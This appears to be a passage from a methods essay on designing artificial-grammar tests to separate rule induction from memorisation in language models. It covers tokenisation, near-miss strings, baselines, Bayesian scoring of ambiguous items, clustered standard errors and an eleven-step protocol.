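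Other published experiments carry the same risk. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu reused invented words such as "deech" and "hift" from an experiment published in 1988. The model o3-mini scored poorly, which suggests that it gained little from any material about that experiment in its training data. But if it had scored 100%, the researchers could not have told whether it had learned the pattern from the prompt or from its training data.

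Replacing the letters of an old grammar doesn't make it new, because the arrows stay the same. This is true of all 7,893,600 ways to relabel the standard grammar's five letters using the English alphabet. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, found that it is hard to disguise something a model already knows. They showed three models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations, and asked about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before nouns. From 16 sentence pairs, the models could name 59% to 80% of the 195 languages. When the researchers swapped characters within a language's own alphabet, Qwen3.6 still recognised a few languages by their accents. A cipher that also replaced the accents reduced recognition to 4% or less.

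Sampling the diagram itself at random is safer. A program picks the number of states, the letters, the arrows and the states where a string may end, then discards diagrams that allow too few strings of the required length. The program can also check that each grammar is new. Every finite-state grammar has a unique smallest diagram in which no two arrows with the same letter leave the same state, so the program can reduce each grammar to that form and compare it, ignoring the letters, with published grammars and those it has already sampled.

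A new grammar may still match a model's existing biases. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that GPT-3 models, especially the larger ones, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the sequences became more complex. If the allowed strings are more repetitive than the forbidden ones, a model with this bias will score above chance before seeing any examples. Grammars that resemble human languages raise a similar problem. When Taguchi and Sproat (2025) had models construct languages in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, the models handled patterns common in real languages more easily than rare ones. Sampling a grammar at random prevents a model from recalling it, but the evaluator still has to measure these biases.

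### Letters and tokens

The evaluator next has to choose symbols for the strings. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) notes that tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually merge common runs of two to four characters and attach spaces or commas to their neighbours. The same characters can also become different tokens in different places. In an example from *Debugging code world models* (2026), "-." is a single token by itself, but that token doesn't appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenised, and a model asked to split the text at "-." gave the wrong result.

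Differences in tokenisation can ruin a test string. VRXV is useful only because all its letter pairs are familiar. Suppose a tokeniser splits the training string MVRXV into MV, RX and V, but splits VRXV into VR and XV. The test string then shares all its letter pairs with the training string but none of its tokens. If VR is also rare as a token in the rest of the training list, the model could reject VRXV just because that token is unfamiliar, and the evaluator would mistake this for knowledge of the rule.

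The evaluator should count fragments over both letters and tokens, and balance the test strings on both counts. The token count requires running the tokeniser on the complete prompt, because a letter that is one token by itself may merge with the separator beside it.

Separators can keep letters in separate tokens, but they may make the task easier or harder. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) reports that slashes between letters could make information about rhymes easier to extract from a model, but in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, commas between letters lowered accuracy. Evaluators can instead use common symbols that always remain separate tokens. Very rare tokens are a bad choice because they lowered scores when a model learned from a prompt. If a company doesn't publish its tokeniser, the evaluator can run the test in two formats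 and check whether the conclusion changes.

Tokenisation can also exaggerate the difference between familiar and new items. In *Rule or Rote?*, Blackwell tested five models with up to nine billion parameters on the English past tense. They added -ed to 96% to 100% of familiar verbs but only 53% to 76% of invented ones. However, the tokeniser often keeps "walked" whole and splits an unfamiliar verb into pieces, so, as Blackwell acknowledges, tokenisation may account for part of the gap. Artificial strings avoid this problem if the familiar and new ones consist of the same tokens.

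### Forbidden strings that are hard to reject

Random strings of letters are usually forbidden by the grammar, but they are too easy to reject. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, give a general method for making harder forbidden strings. To make an allowed string, their program picks a length, with each possible length equally likely, and then samples a string of that length. Half the forbidden strings are allowed strings with random edits, usually only a few, and the other half are random strings. A parser checks each forbidden string, and the program tries again if the grammar allows it.

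A random change to an allowed string can produce another allowed string, so each altered string has to be checked against the grammar. Researchers can't do this exactly for natural language. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* altered English sentences at random and had a language model judge 5,000 of the results. The model judged about 94% to be ungrammatical, so about 6% of the "ungrammatical" labels may have been wrong. With an artificial grammar, a correct parser makes no such errors.

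Even a checked near miss may be easy to reject for the wrong reason. There are 16 ways to replace one letter of MTTV with another of the standard grammar's five letters, and all 16 results are forbidden. But 13 of them contain an illegal pair or begin with an illegal letter, so they don't require knowledge of anything beyond pairs and first letters. Only these three do:

| Near miss | Why the grammar forbids it |
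|---|---|
| VTTV | T can't follow an opening V |
| MVTV | A string that reaches T after MV has to stop |
| MTTT | A string can't stop after MTTT |

If the evaluator keeps every near miss, the test will mostly measure whether the model has learned which pairs of symbols are legal. The program should generate far more near misses than it needs and keep those made entirely of fragments from the training strings. It can then select a set that matches the allowed strings in chunk strength. The three strings in the table still contain illegal triples if string boundaries count as symbols. Excluding those triples as well requires a grammar with longer dependencies, such as a biconditional grammar.

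Additions and deletions also change a string's length, which a model may use as a cue. Replacing a letter keeps the length the same and gives each near miss an allowed partner that differs from it in one place. Comparing partners removes much of the irrelevant variation. For Dutch sentences in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B gave the acceptable sentence in a matched pair the higher probability per token 84% of the time. When the researchers compared any acceptable sentence with any unacceptable one, the figure was 62%. The evaluator should report both comparisons, because a model that can pick out the allowed string in a matched pair may still be unable to tell whether a single string is allowed.

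### Scores without useful examples

A pretrained model can classify some strings correctly before it has seen any training strings, so the evaluator should also test it without them. If the allowed strings and near misses are well balanced, the model should then score about 50%. Rolf Reber and Perruchet recommend using control groups mainly for this kind of check. In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, they predicted the scores of 11 untrained groups from features such as doubled letters and the number of different letters, and the predictions correlated at .74 with the actual scores. An evaluator can balance these features before running any model.

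Examples can replace a model's earlier preferences, as training did with people. It is therefore better to discard unbalanced test strings and report each score separately than to subtract one score from the other.

The evaluator also needs a baseline with uninformative examples to check whether a model's gains come from learning from the examples. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 answered 5.9 percentage points more questions correctly with 128 sentence pairs than with only the name of the language. But its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that the translations no longer matched, so the text had probably helped mainly by drawing on what the model had already learned about the language. After the researchers disguised the language with the cipher, shuffling the same number of pairs lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Gemma 4 and 6.1 for Qwen3.6.

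Scrambling the letters within each training string has a similar purpose in an artificial-grammar test. The program should remove any scrambled strings that match a test string. The evaluator can also show the model training strings from a different grammar that uses the same letters. This takes little extra work, because the test already needs many grammars.

These comparisons are easier to run on models than on people. A person can't forget one list before studying another, but a model carries nothing over between separate prompts. The same model can therefore judge the same strings after useful examples, scrambled examples or no examples. With fine-tuning, each condition has to start from a new copy of the original weights.

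Another check is to remove the examples that a particular answer depends on. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, did this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition in which solvers work out an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one question depended on a word found in only one example. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, two questions need *hoti*, the word for "is", which only one example contains. After the researchers deleted such an example, three leading models seldom reported that information was missing, although they were instructed to, and they often still answered correctly.

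Those answers may have come from memory of the language or the published puzzle, or from reasonable inference, since a missing word can share its stem with one in the remaining examples. An artificial grammar lets an evaluator remove the evidence more precisely. For example, a program can delete every training string of the standard grammar that contains RR, then check whether the model still accepts VXRRM. If it does, it may have learned the grammar before the test, or it may have inferred that R can repeat because T does.

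### Examples that fit several rules

A learner can be entirely reasonable and still choose a different rule from the one the evaluator had in mind, because any finite list of strings fits many grammars. Suppose the training strings are XYX, XYYX and XYYYX. All three fit each of these rules:

- **Frame:** one or more Ys between two Xs.
- **Mirror:** the string reads the same in both directions.
- **Fragments:** the string begins and ends with X, and contains only the pairs XY, YY and YX.
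- **Count:** the string contains exactly two Xs.

| Test string | Frame | Mirror | Fragments | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XYYYYX | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| XYXYX | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| YXXY | reject | accept | reject | accept |

XYYYYX works as a held-out string, but it can't show which rule the learner chose because all four rules give the same answer for it. Each rule gives a different combination of answers for the other two strings, so those two separate all four rules and are more informative than a thousand strings like XYYYYX.

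Scoring XYXYX as right or wrong would also be unfair, since the examples don't settle whether it is allowed. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, address this by calculating how strongly the examples support each answer. They list all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language and give shorter programs more weight. After each example, they discard the programs that don't fit it. The probability of an answer is then

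$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{\text{total weight of the fitting programs that give that answer}}{\text{total weight of all the fitting programs}}$$

Two of the four rules above allow XYXYX. If these four were the only candidates and had equal weight, the probability that the string is allowed would be 1/2, and accepting it would be as justified as rejecting it.

Ozelim and Zenil found that models could answer up to 92% of questions correctly while assigning very different probabilities to the possible answers than this calculation does. Of the 46 model set-ups whose probabilities they could read, 45 were further from the calculation than a source that typed at random. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model considered the same alternatives as the evaluator. The mismatch doesn't mean that the models reasoned badly, because Ozelim and Zenil didn't tell them about the programming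 language or the weights.

For small grammars, an evaluator can apply the same idea by listing every grammar that fits the training strings, as Gupta and colleagues did with three-state grammars. If nearly all of them agree on a test string, the evaluator can fairly score the model's answer as right or wrong. The best of these are strings that a fragment matcher would get wrong. Strings on which the grammars disagree can still show which rule a model's answers follow, but they shouldn't count towards its accuracy.

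The rivals should include any shortcut that the prompt makes available. After Zhang and colleagues disguised the languages, correct translations raised accuracy, but mainly when the language had the same grammatical feature as the translation. Given Japanese translations, which put the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly described 74% of the languages without that order as verb-final, compared with 15% when it had no translations. The researchers detected this copying by separately examining the cases where it gives the wrong answer.

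### How many grammars the test needs

Test strings from the same grammar are not independent evidence. If a grammar is easy for a model, the model will tend to do well on all of its strings, so testing another 50 adds little information about how it would do on a different grammar. The sample size is therefore the number of grammars, just as it is the number of participants in a psychology experiment.

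*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect. If each grammar supplies $n$ strings and scores within a grammar have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ strings carry as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+\rho(n-1)}$$

independent ones. Take 1,000 strings from 20 grammars, 50 from each, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 0.1 × 49, or 5.9, so the test is worth about 170 independent strings. For a model near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/170}$, or 3.8 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 strings as independent would give 1.6 points. A score of 54% would then look reliably better than guessing, although it is only about one standard error above chance.

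| Grammars | Strings per grammar | Total strings | Equivalent independent strings | Standard error near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 1,695 | 1.2 points |

Spreading the same 1,000 strings over 100 grammars improves the estimate much more than drawing ten times as many strings from the same 20 grammars, which barely improves it.

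The correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption, and the evaluator has to estimate the real value from a trial run. After the full run, the standard error can come directly from the scores. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that, for a test of this size, is almost exactly equal to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

where $D_c$ is the total, over all the strings of grammar $c$, of each score minus the overall average. Scores above and below the average cancel out, so $D_c$ is largest when a grammar's strings tend to fall on the same side of it. In a real reading test with several questions per passage, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

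The formula becomes unreliable with few grammars. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups (here, grammars) and reports that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for small tests and favours a Bayesian model that includes the grouping. Twenty grammars are therefore too few for the usual methods, even if each grammar has many strings.

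The evaluator can calculate in advance how many strings the test needs. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true score of 55% from guessing at 50% requires the equivalent of about 785 independent strings. If results on strings from the same grammar have a correlation of 0.1, that means about 150 grammars with ten strings each (about 1,500 strings) or 93 grammars with 50 each (about 4,650 strings).

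When comparing two models, the evaluator should give both the same strings and analyse the difference string by string. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of .5, using the same strings halves the variance of the difference. Comparing eighteen models involves 153 pairs, about eight of which would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library for model evaluations, corrects for this across all pairs and calculates grouped standard errors and required sample sizes.

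Asking a model the same question again doesn't create new data. Averaging several answers removes some of the randomness in its answers, but not the differences between grammars. If the model answers immediately, using its probability of saying "yes" removes that randomness without repeating the question. Evan Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) for this purpose, because doing so can change the model's average score and increase the differences between questions.

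### Scores near 100% and the cost of retraining

A test can't separate models that all get nearly everything right. Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and found that fine-tuning on enough strings brought every model they tested close to a perfect score. Current models are stronger, and can write a program to search for the grammar if the evaluator allows it.

More complicated grammars would lower the scores. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* reports that scores fall sharply from context-free to context-sensitive languages, and that even the reasoning model o3 scored 25% on the context-sensitive ones. But a model that has found the rule may still score low on such grammars because it makes mistakes in applying it.

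Reducing the number of training strings is a cleaner way to make the test harder. The evaluator can test a model after 5, 10, 20 and 40 strings and record how many it needs to reach a fixed level, such as an AUC of 0.9. Ozelim and Zenil compare this kind of count with the number of strings their exact calculation needs. If the calculation needs eight strings and the model needs 32, the model's efficiency is 8/32, or 0.25. Two models that eventually reach 100% can still differ on this measure. The comparison also helps the evaluator avoid making the test too hard, since no learner can be expected to find a rule that the strings don't yet determine.

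Each extra grammar requires only a few more model calls with prompting but a new training run with fine-tuning, so an evaluator who fine-tunes may have to accept fewer grammars with more strings each. Calculating contextual memorisation exactly takes even more training. For 256 training strings in each of 100 grammars, an evaluator would have to train 25,700 models, one on each complete list and one on each list with a single string left out. In their study of memorisation, Ghosh and colleagues used an estimate that avoids training so many models, and they found that its error was low.

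Another option is to split each training list in half and train one copy of the model on each half. This takes only two runs per grammar and makes every string familiar to one copy and new to the other. But each copy learns from half as many strings, so it may memorise more of them than a model trained on the full list would.

### Meaningless strings and ordinary benchmarks

Evaluators usually care more about whether a high score on an ordinary benchmark comes from memory than about artificial grammars. The evidence is mixed on whether a model's results on artificial grammars predict how much it relies on memory in ordinary benchmarks.

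Some findings held when Ghosh and colleagues repeated their memorisation experiments with natural-language text. Contextual memorisation was still useful, because some texts are easier than others to predict without having seen them. Training that temporarily left out strings the model had already learned was also effective.

Their results comparing fine-tuning and prompting on artificial languages only partly held on MNLI, a widely used benchmark of sentence pairs. Fine-tuning again did better than prompting on new items of the same kind. But it also did better on items of a different kind, where the two methods had done equally well with artificial languages. The researchers attribute this difference to problems with MNLI, which models may have seen in training and which doesn't clearly define what counts as a different kind of item. They may be right, but many ordinary benchmarks have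 the same problems, so a result that disappears under these conditions is of limited use for predicting benchmark scores.

Learners can also rank differently on artificial languages than on natural text. Butoi and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on 18 formal languages, and two older recurrent types often did better than the Transformer. Yet most current language models are Transformers, because Transformers learn natural language so well.

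A more basic reason for caution is that an artificial-grammar test measures what a model can do without relevant memories, while performance on an ordinary benchmark depends on which memories it has. A model may be good at inducing rules and still answer from memory when it can. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.6% when it received only the name of each language and 82.9% when it saw 1,024 sentence pairs instead. Among the languages that none of the three models could identify, neither of the two open models beat a program that always gave the most common answer. A score on artificial strings alone would not have let anyone predict this contrast.

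None of these studies correlated models' scores on artificial grammars with how much the same models recall on an ordinary benchmark. Such a study would need many models, since each supplies only one data point. For a particular benchmark, altering the benchmark itself is more direct, either by disguising its content, as Zhang and colleagues did, or by deleting necessary information, as Majmudar and Filatova did. Artificial grammars are more useful for testing whether a model can infer a new rule at all, and for checking whether a proposed measure of memorisation works when the evaluator knows exactly what the model has seen.

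### A protocol

1. **Set the conditions.** Decide whether the model will learn from prompts or fine-tuning, and whether it may reason in writing or run code. Match the way people will use it.
2. **Name the rivals.** Write programs that classify strings by familiar fragments, by the most similar training string, and by any other shortcut the prompt allows.
3. **Sample new grammars.** Start with about 150 for a test with prompts. Reject any whose diagram matches a published one, even with different letters.
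4. **Choose the symbols.** Run each model's tokeniser on complete prompts and confirm that every symbol remains a separate token.
5. **Divide the strings.** Split each grammar's allowed strings at random into training and test strings. Confirm that no test string appears in training.
6. **Write the near misses.** Replace letters in the allowed test strings and use a parser to confirm that the results are forbidden. Balance the two kinds for length, chunk strength over letters and tokens, and similarity to training strings.
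7. **Check what the examples determine.** For small grammars, list the alternatives that fit the training strings. Score only test strings on which nearly all of them agree, and include many that the rival programs get wrong.
8. **Run a trial.** Use about 20 extra grammars to estimate the correlation within grammars and find training lists that produce neither guessing nor perfect scores. Then fix the number of grammars and the analysis.
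9. **Run every baseline.** Test each model with the real training strings, with none, with scrambled ones and with strings from another grammar. Give the rival programs the same training and test strings.
10. **Analyse by grammar.** Report the AUC, the accuracy on matched pairs and the results for each kind of near miss. Use standard errors that group strings by grammar, compare models on the same strings, and correct for the number of comparisons.
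11. **Replace the grammars.** Publish the generating program and the results, but sample new grammars for the next round, because later models may have read the old ones.
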